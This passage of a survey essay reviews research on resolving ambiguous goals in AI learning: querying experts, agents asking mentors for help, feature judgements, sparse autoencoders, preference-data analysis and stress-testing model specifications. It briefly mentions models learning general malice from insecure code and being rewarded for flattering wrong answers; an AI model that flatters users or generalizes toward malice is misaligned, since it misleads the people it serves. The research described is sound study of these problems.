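The most serious problem is that the true rule may not be among the candidates. Suppose the system assumes that one feature matters, but the person actually requires both 3 and 13. Only the last of the five cases contains both, so the person answers "no" four times and then "yes", and the system concludes that the feature is 1. Every answer was correct, but someone who cared only about feature 1 would have given the same ones. Asking about a case with only feature 1 would expose the mistake, but the system has no reason to ask a question when all its remaining hypotheses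 predict the same answer.

### Asking an expert which variables matter

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies systems that learn by copying an expert. In its example, a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the demonstrations but is useless on the road. A network given images without the dashboard drives better.

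Each of n observed variables may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2^n possible causal graphs. The team trained a single network for all of them. Its input includes a list of the variables it may use, and the others are set to zero. The system then:

1. acts with randomly chosen lists and records the situations that come up
2. finds the situations in which the lists lead to the most different actions
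3. asks the expert what to do in those situations
4. gives each variable a weight according to how well the lists that include it match the expert.

The last step assumes that each variable contributes separately to how good a list is, so the system can estimate n weights instead of scoring 2^n graphs. This is the same kind of reduction as in the example with 20 features.

The method found the right variables in two simulated control tasks. In MountainCar, where a car has to get out of a valley, three variables gave eight possible graphs. Three perfect yes-or-no answers could separate eight candidates, though one test used 20 expert queries. DAgger, an older method that asks the expert about the situations the learner gets into, needed hundreds of queries for a similar result. In Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot and has 14 variables, DAgger needed tens of thousands.

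The method depends on having variables that are either entirely relevant or entirely irrelevant. When the team mixed the three MountainCar variables, the score after 20 queries fell from −140 to −165. For Atari games, another network compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, and expert queries were ineffective. The experts were trained programs, which can answer any number of questions. Trying out the different lists and comparing the total rewards worked better, but a system can't do that when the reward is what is in doubt. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) notes that learning cleanly separated variables is almost impossible without building in some bias.

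Collecting more answers does not make up for poorly chosen questions. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which systems learned rewards from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. Even after many comparisons, the systems failed to distinguish the true reward from features that merely accompanied it.

### Inventing the cases

The situation that would settle a question may never come up in training. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley onto another track. A person who wants to minimize deaths and a person who refuses to cause harm actively will make the same choice if either track is empty or if the current track has fewer people. They will choose differently if both tracks have people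 on them and the current one has more. If training never includes that case, no number of labels will separate the two views.

Their method, ReQueST, creates such cases. It first learns a model of how the environment behaves, and trains several reward models on whatever labels are available. It then searches for a sequence of events τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where p(τ) is how likely the sequence is in the environment, and J is one of four measures of how useful a label would be. They favour

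- behaviour on which the reward models disagree
- behaviour to which they give high rewards
- behaviour to which they give low rewards
- behaviour unlike anything labelled so far.

Asking about highly rewarded behaviour partly solves the problem of the missing true rule, because it can reveal a mistake all the candidates share. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. The early reward models wrongly predicted that continuing past the goal in the same direction would be good. ReQueST showed this behaviour to a simulated user, who labelled it neutral.

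The final reward model in this test recognized every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents that had learned only from behaviour in the training environment failed 75% of the time. The researchers designed the test to produce this contrast by putting the trap where a training run would rarely go. A fairer comparison is with cases drawn at random from the same model of the environment. ReQueST still needed fewer labels than this method in the trap task and in digit recognition, and performed much better in a car-racing game.

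The number λ sets how realistic the cases have to be. In the task with the trap, ReQueST worked only when it was free to invent impossible jumps. In the racing game, that freedom produced incomprehensible sequences, and the method worked best when it started from real situations and kept to possible moves. The simulated users had access to the true reward and could label anything, so these experiments don't show how often a real person would be unable to answer. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people might be unable to judge behaviour in complex tasks such as managing a public transit system.

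### Letting a pretrained model choose

A simpler approach is active learning, in which the model chooses which unlabelled examples people should label. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) used the most basic version, in which the model chooses the examples where it is least confident of its answer.

They tested it on a version of the Waterbirds photographs in which 95% of training birds had the matching background. The model started with 40 labelled images and requested 320 more, five at a time, with retraining after each batch. It was ultimately 11 percentage points more accurate than a model that received the same number of labels for random images, and it matched that model's final accuracy with a fifth of the labels. Birds on the wrong background were heavily overrepresented among its requests, though it was given no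 indication that backgrounds were a problem.

The benefit depended on pretraining. Without it, the same kind of network did no better when it selected images than when it was given random ones, and sometimes did worse. It selected more images with water in the background, whatever the bird. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes features such as the bird and the background easier to separate. To test this, they trained a simple classifier to identify, from the networks' internal features, which of the four combinations of bird and background an image showed. It was right 40% of the time with pretraining and 31% without, compared with 25% for guessing. The difference supports their explanation but is modest.

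In principle, one answer is enough to choose between the bird and the background. The model probably needed many more because the labels also had to teach it what a waterbird looks like. DivDis needed only a handful of labels in its own Waterbirds test because it had already learned its candidate rules from a larger labelled set.

The savings were smaller on the other datasets, where random selection needed between 1.3 and 1.8 times as many labels. On satellite images and tumour tissue, which look very different from the pretraining photographs, active learning was no better than random selection. Like DivDis and D-BAT, the model is limited to the kinds of example in the unlabelled set.

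### Guarantees when the agent can ask for help

None of these experiments guarantees that an agent will ask before it makes a disastrous mistake. Several theoretical papers do prove such guarantees, for agents that keep asking a person for help while they act.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that starts with a list of possible models of the person it imitates, each with a prior weight. It updates the weights whenever it sees the person act. At each step, it considers only the leading models, meaning those whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all models with equal or greater weight. The probability that it takes an action is the lowest probability any leading model gives that action, and it asks for help with the probability left over. For example, if there are two leading models, and one gives two actions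 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the agent takes the first action with probability 0.6, takes the second with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.3.

The main assumption is that the true model is on the list. If its prior weight is w, it stays among the leading models forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. The probability θ of asking at each step satisfies

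E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of actions. Since this sum is finite, the agent asks less and less often, though it may never stop completely. Cohen and colleagues also prove that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge, it remains unlikely with the agent in charge, as long as the true model stays among the leading ones.

The bound depends heavily on the prior. Because α must be well below w, the bound grows with about the fourth power of 1/w. Doubling the number of equally likely candidates adds one question to the ideal count but multiplies this bound by about 16.

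In practice, the agent can ask far fewer questions than the bound allows. In the paper's example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and there are 531,441 possible models of how she chooses. The agent asked the travel agent about 487 times in 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which involved a client request, and no client left. With equal prior weights, the bound for the same settings is about 2 × 10^50 questions. Twenty perfect answers could separate this many models. The agent asked far more than that partly because the travel agent varies her choices at random, so each one is only weak evidence.

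*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the prior weights with an assumption about similarity. It assumes that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with any extra danger growing at most in proportion to the distance between the two situations. The agent aims to avoid catastrophe over T steps almost as reliably as its human mentor, while asking the mentor for help in a share of steps that shrinks as T grows.

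Similarity alone is not enough. In the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor in a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is provably almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and lets the right action vary independently between them, so an answer about one section doesn't help with the others, just as when every rule for 20 features is allowed.

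The guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too rich. One measure of richness is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a rule for every possible pattern of answers. For the three priors over 20 features, it is 4, 19 and 1,048,574, very close to the numbers of questions they need. (The proof also requires that the situations are not too concentrated. If an adversary can pick each one exactly, it needs a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension.)

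The agent has two reasons to ask. It asks at random from time to time to learn which policy in the class is right, and it asks whenever the current situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some mistakes are permanent. If n numbers describe each situation, both the number of questions and the total reward lost relative to the mentor grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out the other factors in the bound gives these figures:

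| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a question, after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^4 |
| 5 | 32% | 10^12 |
| 20 | 72% | 10^42 |

Plaut and colleagues call the growth "only barely sublinear" when n is large. Their agent starts with no data, and they expect that starting with some could substantially reduce the number of questions. They also assume that the agent can measure distances between situations perfectly. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies agents with no mentor and proves that a cautious one can still learn if the situations come from a fixed distribution.

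In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make an agent cautious by changing what it believes about rewards. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a very bad reward of −L. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, trying anything new could gain it little but lose it a lot. If its expected reward falls to −1, it hands control to a mentor. It also does this at random, with a probability that falls to 1% by the millionth step. The bound on how far the agent falls short of its best mentor depends on the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true environment. Each doubling of the number of candidates therefore adds a fixed amount instead of multiplying the bound by 16. However, the agent is a variant of AIXI, an idealized learner that no computer can run exactly.

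### When irrelevant disagreements use up the budget

Irrelevant features add few questions if one answer can rule out many of them. If exactly one feature matters, going from 20 features to 40 adds one question, and a million features require only 20 questions. If any set of features may be required, every irrelevant feature adds a question. Some intermediate assumptions are also useful. For example, if exactly three of 1,000 features are required, there are about 166 million possible sets, and the minimum is 28 questions.

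People must answer the most questions when many hypotheses each differ from the true rule in a single place, and that place is different for each hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues identify this as the worst case for their agent, since each answer then rules out only one hypothesis. Filan's blockchain reversals are an example, with a separate rule for each block. If each rule has a millionth of the weight of the ordinary rule and α is one in a trillion, the agent considers them all and has to ask at every new block.

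Raising α would exclude these rules, but α has to stay below the prior weight of the true rule. If people's values take a long description, a simplicity prior gives the true rule a tiny weight. To keep the true rule, the agent must also consider a vast number of silly rules whose descriptions are as short or shorter.

Plaut and colleagues' agent can waste questions even when every policy in its class agrees, because it asks about anything unfamiliar. If the numbers describing an image include ink colour, a new colour can prompt a question just as a new digit can. Plaut and colleagues point out that any description of the situation works if similar descriptions carry similar risks. Leaving out ink colour would therefore solve the problem, but someone has to know that it can be left out. Ebtekar and Cohen define novelty by how short a program can pick out the present moment. The millionth block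 has a very short description, so their agent would also treat it as novel.

None of these guarantees requires the agent to prioritize the highest-stakes questions. An agent can ask as many questions about ink colour as about a dose of medicine, and it may ask about the dose only after people have stopped answering carefully.

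## Asking people about features instead of cases

A person can say that ink colour should never affect an image's label. An answer like this can rule out far more hypotheses than labelling a new image would, because it applies to every case in which the feature varies.

Suppose the double-digit images have ink colour as a third feature, and in training every "one" is blue and every "zero" is black. Then 64 rules fit the training data. Someone who labels a 1 above a 0 in blue ink reduces these to 32, whereas saying that ink colour should not matter leaves only the four rules that depend on the digits alone.

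Here the feature judgement saves four labels. It settles two new images, since a blue 0 above a 0 must be "zero" and a black 1 above a 1 must be "one". It also lets one label cover both the blue and the black version of each mixed pair of digits, which saves two more. With n features, the judgement saves 2^(n−1) labels, or 524,288 when n is 20. If a person goes through all 20 features and says that only two matter, two rules are left (both features are required, or either is enough). One label decides between them, so the person gives 21 answers instead of 1,048,574.

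The same kind of answer would settle Armstrong's happy-video example. If the system has one feature for happy people and another for videos of them, a person's answer that the videos should not matter leaves only the intended rule.

But the savings depend on what the person says and on the system's prior. "Ink colour does matter" still leaves 60 of the 64 rules. If, under the prior, exactly one of 20 features matters, "feature 7 does not matter" rules out only one hypothesis, while a well-chosen case rules out ten. Mistakes also do more harm. Someone who wrongly says ink colour doesn't matter eliminates the right rule along with 59 others.

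### Teaching a robot what matters

A person can't tell a system whether a feature matters if the system doesn't have that feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that carries a cup of coffee over a laptop until a person pushes its arm away. The robot estimates how well its existing features, such as distance from the table, explain the push. If those features explain it badly, the robot asks the person to teach it the missing one.

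The person does this with *feature traces*. They start with the arm where the feature is strongest, directly above the laptop, and move it to where the feature is absent. The system assumes that the feature weakens along the way, so every pair of positions on the trace gives a comparison. A trace of 39 positions, the average in one experiment, gives 741 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, and the robot then uses the original push to work out how much weight to give the feature.

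Twelve people taught a simulated robot three features, with ten traces for each. The features they taught were much closer in quality to those taught by the researchers than to those of an untrained network. Rewards built on the participants' features also generalized better than rewards learned from expert demonstrations. However, the researchers told the participants which features to teach, and all twelve had a technical background.

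Traces can be ambiguous too. The robot's raw measurements included both positions and the rotation of its hand, and accidental correlations between them made it hard to learn from both. The researchers therefore trained each feature on positions alone or rotations alone, so they had to decide beforehand which measurements were relevant. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports that a method that learned rewards directly, without first learning separate features, did better when features were missing.

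A robot may also react to a feature it should ignore. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has trained on ceramic and metal mugs and crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner demonstrates the right movement once. The system then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would make the robot move that way, finds that changing the mug from glass to ceramic is enough, and asks the owner whether the material should matter. If the owner says no, the system copies the demonstration with every other material and trains the robot on the copies. One of the test environments had 81 colours, so one demonstration and one answer could produce dozens of training examples.

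People needed the edited scene to answer well. In a pilot study, five people tried to work out which features had caused a failure just by watching the robot, and none did better than chance. In the main study, 20 people gave 240 answers, and they were significantly more accurate in all three environments when they saw the edited scene. When the changed feature mattered for their assigned goal, they recognized this 79% of the time. The remaining errors are worrying because the system would repeat each one throughout its training data. The method also needs a list of features and software that can edit them, and the researchers supplied both.

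### Asking for reasons

People who compare two options can also say why they prefer one. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) infers that any feature a person leaves out of the explanation is irrelevant to the choice. Suppose two mushrooms differ in all six of their features, and someone prefers the first because of its colour. The system can swap the other five features between the mushrooms in any combination and assume that the preference stays the same, which turns one comparison into 32.

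The researchers tested this with 36 people in three groups, who each answered 30 questions. One group only compared mushrooms, another also compared them feature by feature, and the third did both and described which features were important. The third group's answers produced the most accurate rewards, especially when few features mattered. The feature-by-feature group took significantly longer than the group that only compared mushrooms, but the third group did not, even though it had the most to do. With 12 people per group, this probably reflects differences between the people, so it remains unclear how much time giving reasons adds. The researchers also gave participants the scoring rules to apply, so the participants knew exactly which features mattered.

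When people are asked about their own values, not mentioning a feature is weaker evidence that it doesn't matter to them. Someone who chooses between two edible mushrooms may not mention poison because neither is poisonous. Peng and colleagues guard against this by swapping only the feature values that appear in the pair, so the swap doesn't make either mushroom poisonous.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people correct the reasons a system inferred for their choices. A language model first proposed ten features for each domain, such as privacy and tradition for moral dilemmas or suspense for films. Participants then made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three inferences about what they cared about, which they could remove or adjust. The study had 450 participants for dilemmas, with a typical session of 14 minutes, and 449 for films,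 with a typical session of 10 minutes.

The system predicted people's other choices better when restricted to the ten named features than when restricted to ten random directions in the same 4,096-dimensional space, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The names may not explain much of this improvement. For films, the ten unnamed directions along which the options varied most did about as well.

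Letting people keep or remove each inference improved accuracy by another 4.5 points for dilemmas but made no significant difference for films. People still preferred the corrected summaries of their taste in films, so their approval of a list of features is not good evidence that the list predicts what they will choose.

### Removing features inside a model

A language model has many internal features that nobody chose. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that breaks down a model's activations into a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. People can often name a direction by reading the texts that activate it most.

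Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAEs to edit a classifier in a method they call SHIFT. They trained the classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession fitted the labels equally well. They then

1. estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy on these biographies, which left 67 features with a substantial effect
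2. inspected each of the 67 by hand, using the texts that activated it and the words it made more or less likely
3. judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero
4. optionally, retrained the edited classifier on the same biographies.

They tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that ignores gender should match the gender labels about 50% of the time. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

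| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies with correct labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT did almost as well as training with correct labels for all four groups, without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors. Having people choose which features to remove also worked better than choosing them automatically. When the researchers instead removed the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set, the worst group's score was 62.9%.

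The separation was possible because the language model was trained on general text, in which gender and profession vary separately. If an SAE were trained only on images in which the two digits always match, nothing in its training would lead it to give them separate features. The researchers had also built the misleading correlation into the data themselves and knew to look for gender. The language model had only 70 million parameters, and its SAEs left 1% to 15% of the variation in its activations unexplained. Training SAEs takes a lot of computing power, though developers need to do it only once per model.

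Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the same idea earlier. As Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, it removes a concept's representation while the model is being trained. If a direction v of length one represents the concept, removing it from an activation h leaves

h − (h·v)v,

which has no component along v. Training then has to fit the examples using whatever else the model represents. For instance, a developer who had to fine-tune a model on insecure code could remove the directions for malice, so that learning to be malicious in general would no longer be an easy way to fit the data. The developer has to find the right directions first. If the model represents malice along several directions and the developer removes only one, training can still use the others.

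### Finding out what raters rewarded

Developers often train language models on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses and a rater's choice between them. The two responses usually differ in many ways, so the choice doesn't determine which difference the model should learn from. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) try to find the differences that predict the choices. They train a sparse autoencoder with 32 features on the differences between responses, and about four features are active for each pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

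Across seven datasets, these features predicted choices with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary, uninterpretable reward model. Raters in one dataset had explained their choices, and 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one feature active for that pair, versus 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts account for much of the signal in such data.

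On LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, refusing a request reduced a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In most of the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response properly refused a toxic request and the other gave an unsafe answer. People overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. The researchers reversed the choice in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no significant loss on other tests.

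One judgement about one feature changed 1,000 labels, and finding that feature required reading at most 32 descriptions. However, the judgement was about refusing toxic requests, so reversing every pair that involved a refusal would presumably also have rewarded refusals of harmless requests.

Bhalla and colleagues describe a system that shows developers the concepts that separate preferred from rejected responses and lets them choose which ones the model should not learn. One way to carry out the choice is to change the reward:

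r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ·s(x, y),

where r is the original reward for giving response y to prompt x, s measures how strongly y expresses the unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns 2 points and a flattering wrong answer earns 3, with flattery scores of 0 and 2. If λ is 1, the flattering answer drops to 1 point and loses. If λ is 0.25, it drops only to 2.5 and still wins, so someone has to choose λ well.

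Their other methods are inoculation prompting, filtering out the examples that the concept explains, and steering the model's activations towards the concept during training, which reduces the pressure to learn it. To test all four, they rewrote 5% of a model's training data to teach it traits such as formality or overconfidence. Each method substantially reduced some of the traits, although filtering was less reliable for traits that spread through a whole response. Because the researchers had added the traits, the experiment tested how well the methods remove a known concept, not whether a developer would notice an unknown one. Their derivation also assumes that the rewarded behaviours are statistically independent. If flattery usually comes with warmth, a penalty on one will probably reduce the other.

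### Where feature judgements fail

People can't always name or demonstrate what they care about. Bobu and colleagues suggest that someone might know that comfort is the missing feature but not know how to teach it to a robot arm. Features inside a model can be just as hard to name. Marks and colleagues gave up on using SHIFT with individual neurons because they could interpret almost none of them in that model. People also have to think of a feature before they can mention it. Telling a system that consciousness matters for happiness is the weaker kind of answer, which rules out few hypotheses. The system still has to learn how consciousness matters and to recognize when it is absent.

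Many features matter only in some contexts. A robot's distance from a stove, for example, matters only when the stove is hot. A judgement restricted to one context rules out fewer generalizations. If someone says only that ink colour doesn't matter when the two digits match, 16 of the 64 rules remain, compared with four if they say it never matters.

In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) ask people about context directly. The robot shows a person two situations and asks in which it better respects a given feature, such as keeping its distance from the stove. If the stove is off in both, the person can answer that they are equal. With simulated users, robots that had learned features this way later needed a tenth as many comparisons as the baseline methods to learn a new reward. But learning the features had already taken 100 questions for each one that depended on context,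 and the robots still sometimes failed to learn that a feature was irrelevant when the stove was off or the cup was empty.

In one study, 12 people each answered 100 questions about each of two features, in sessions of 70 to 90 minutes. Their ratings of the result levelled off after about 50 questions. Six of them wanted much the same thing for how far a robot with a sharp utensil should stay from a person, while the other six wanted five different variations. One person's judgement about when a feature matters may therefore not work for everyone.

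Preference data has the same problem. Movva and colleagues found that jokes made people more likely to prefer a response on Reddit, but less likely to prefer it in a dataset of conversations with an assistant. If a developer combines the two datasets and asks whether people like jokes, the answer will be wrong for at least one of them.

An accurate description of a feature can still mislead. In one dataset, emphasizing sustainability reduced a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, sustainability mostly seemed irrelevant to what the user had asked. Someone who saw only the description might conclude instead that the raters didn't care about the environment, though 75% of them had identified as left-wing or centrist. A model could still learn to avoid the subject even when it is relevant, and a developer who hadn't read the examples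 wouldn't know what to correct.

Other descriptions are incomplete. The language model in that study wrote each one from five examples, and the researchers kept only those that predicted the feature's activity on other pairs significantly better than chance. That is a weak test for deciding what to delete from a model. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and recommend reading examples across the feature's whole range. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that people find SAE features far more interpretable than raw activations. Even so, a feature can respond to something its description leaves out, and removing it would then have side effects.

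Some researchers try to avoid the guesswork by giving features their meanings during training. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser, 2025) assigns chosen concepts to known directions, using labels for fewer than 0.1% of examples per concept, so that a developer can later delete a concept such as "red". This works only for concepts that someone chose beforehand. Labels can also be too coarse. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model with named internal concepts. The model's pretraining labels record that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, but not which words express it, so the developers added a training phase with labels for individual words.

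Finally, the full list of features is usually too long to read. Marks and colleagues' SAEs had nearly 600,000 features in total, for a model with only 70 million parameters. At a minute per feature, one person could read the 67 features they inspected in just over an hour, but would need about 1,200 eight-hour days to read the full list. They kept the list short by ranking features by their effect on the training examples. That ranking leaves out any feature that had little effect in training, even if it would determine the classifier's answer in a new situation.

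## Using language models to judge which differences matter

A list of 600,000 features is too long for a person to read, but not for a language model. People have written a great deal about what matters to them, and a model trained on that writing has probably absorbed much of their sense of relevance. It could therefore sort the candidate differences before anyone looks at them:

1. Someone, or another program, describes each candidate difference in words, such as "the label could depend on the top digit or on the ink colour".
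2. The language model ranks the differences, or discards those that seem irrelevant.
3. People see only what is left.

The language model then serves as a prior that nobody had to write as a formula. It should do well on Filan's two examples, which most of the other priors got wrong. Philosophers and novelists have written a lot about bodies that behave normally without being conscious, but hardly anyone has written that money should become undesirable when the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, so a model asked which of these changes matters would very likely choose consciousness.

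*LLM-Select* (2024) describes three ways to get a ranking of features from a language model, given little more than the names of the features and the target. The model can score each feature's importance, rank all the features at once, or pick them one at a time in a dialogue. Picking one at a time may miss the best set, because two features are sometimes useful only together.

### Masks for a robot's reward

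Language models can also reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations, and *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a robot arm that hands over a mug of coffee near a table, a laptop and a person. If someone guides the arm in a wide curve, they may want it to avoid the laptop or stay close to the person, or they may simply prefer curved paths.

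The simulated users cared about up to five features, such as the mug's distance from the laptop. For each feature, a user could want more of it, want less of it, or not care. Excluding the user who cares about nothing, this gives 3^5 − 1 = 242 possible preferences. A correct judgement that only distance from the laptop matters reduces these to two, and a demonstration can show whether the user wants the mug near the laptop or far from it.

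The robot's state consists of 19 numbers, mostly positions and rotations. The language model GPT-4o reads the user's instruction and marks each number as relevant (mⱼ = 1) or irrelevant (mⱼ = 0). Training then adds a penalty to the usual loss:

L_mask = Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|,

where r is the learned reward and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise added to number j. Suppose the model has marked the person's position as irrelevant, but changing it raises the reward from 3.0 to 3.4. The penalty is then 0.4, which pushes the reward function to ignore that number.

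A method that used the instruction only as an input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. On a real robot arm, GPT-4o's masks reduced the regret of the chosen movements by 44.8% compared with that method, and perfect masks reduced it by 59.4%.

Hwang and colleagues also tried deleting the numbers marked irrelevant. This worked with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's, probably because the robot can't learn from an input that GPT-4o has wrongly deleted. With a penalty instead of deletion, the robot can still learn to use that input if the demonstrations show that it matters. A filter for value questions should also be reversible, so that later evidence can restore a difference the model has discarded.

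Some instructions were deliberately vague, such as "stay away". In those cases, another model, GPT-5, compared the demonstration with the shortest path and proposed clearer instructions. The right one was among its proposals 76.4% of the time. The table shows how well the masks matched the truth:

| Instruction | Share of numbers marked relevant that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that the mask kept |
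|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified by the model | 71% | 88% |

For a filter, the last column matters more. People can cross an irrelevant item off a short list, but they never see an important item that the model has discarded. With clear instructions, the model made only the harmless kind of mistake. Clarifying the vague ones removed a lot of clutter but didn't help to keep what mattered, and the masks still discarded 12% of it. (The drop from 91% to 88% is within the noise.)

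This was also a fairly easy test, because the researchers had already named all 19 numbers and a clear instruction named the object that mattered. The model mainly had to match words and didn't have to work out what people care about.

### Finding where a specification is unclear

Finding the questions that a set of written rules leaves open is harder. Developers describe how their models should behave in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Like a training set, such a document fits many generalizations, because two readers can accept every sentence and still disagree about a new case.

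Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such cases using requests that make two values hard to satisfy together. They sampled 150,000 pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had a language model write a request for each pair. In one, a user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. The team also generated versions in which the user clearly leans towards one of the values, which brought the total to more than 410,000 scenarios.

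Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), once for each value in the pair. The disagreement on a scenario x is

D(x) = max{SD(scores for value 1), SD(scores for value 2)},

where SD is the standard deviation across models. If half the models score 2 and half score 5, D is 1.5, which was the threshold for high disagreement. If eleven score 5 and one scores 2, D is below 0.9, so the measure passes over a lone dissenter of that size. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement among most of the models.

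To see whether disagreement indicates a fault in the rules, Zhang and colleagues had three models check the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. The checkers flagged all five answers in 9.7% of the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. When the researchers read examples, they often found that the spec was at fault. In some, helping with a risky request broke a safety rule, while refusing broke the rule to assume the user has good intentions.

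Disagreement is therefore a good way to rank scenarios for people to read. The compliance check is less reliable, because any two checkers agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. It can also miss differences that people would care about. For example, all five models refused to tell a frightened user how to build a gun and passed the check, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves.

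He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured the ambiguity of 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution by having five open models judge whether responses complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the scenarios. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of scenarios. Telling the judges how to interpret a rule, for instance narrowly or broadly, usually made them more consistent.

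They also propose rewriting rules automatically, by looking for the set of rules C that minimizes

maxₛ D_C(s) + λΩ(C),

where D_C(s) is the judges' disagreement about scenario s and Ω penalizes unwanted changes such as extra length. This makes a rule clearer, but not necessarily closer to what people want. "Follow the bottom digit" would score as well as "follow the top digit", even if the top digit is the dose of medicine. A person therefore has to approve the new wording. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a system with this step, in which a program traces a disagreement between models to a section of the rules and drafts a correction for a person to review.

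The closest match to the three-step proposal is VeriSpec, which Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) present in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. It checks the text of the rules without needing to observe any model's behaviour. The researchers divided OpenAI's Model Spec into 405 rules, which form 81,810 pairs. They grouped related rules into 32 sets and had Claude Opus 5 look for conflicts within each set. To report a conflict, Claude had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied, and show that nothing else in the document resolved it.

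This produced 13 candidate conflicts at a cost of $55.62, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. In one, a developer whose program will process the output wants only a translation of the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule requires the model to add no comment, and another requires it to point out false premises.

Without the requirement for evidence, the same model reported 221 conflicts in the same sets of rules, and only three were real. When the researchers gave it the whole document and asked for inconsistencies, none of its 16 reports was correct. A filter should therefore have to justify its choices with concrete cases. Nobody has a complete list of the spec's conflicts, so we don't know how many VeriSpec missed.

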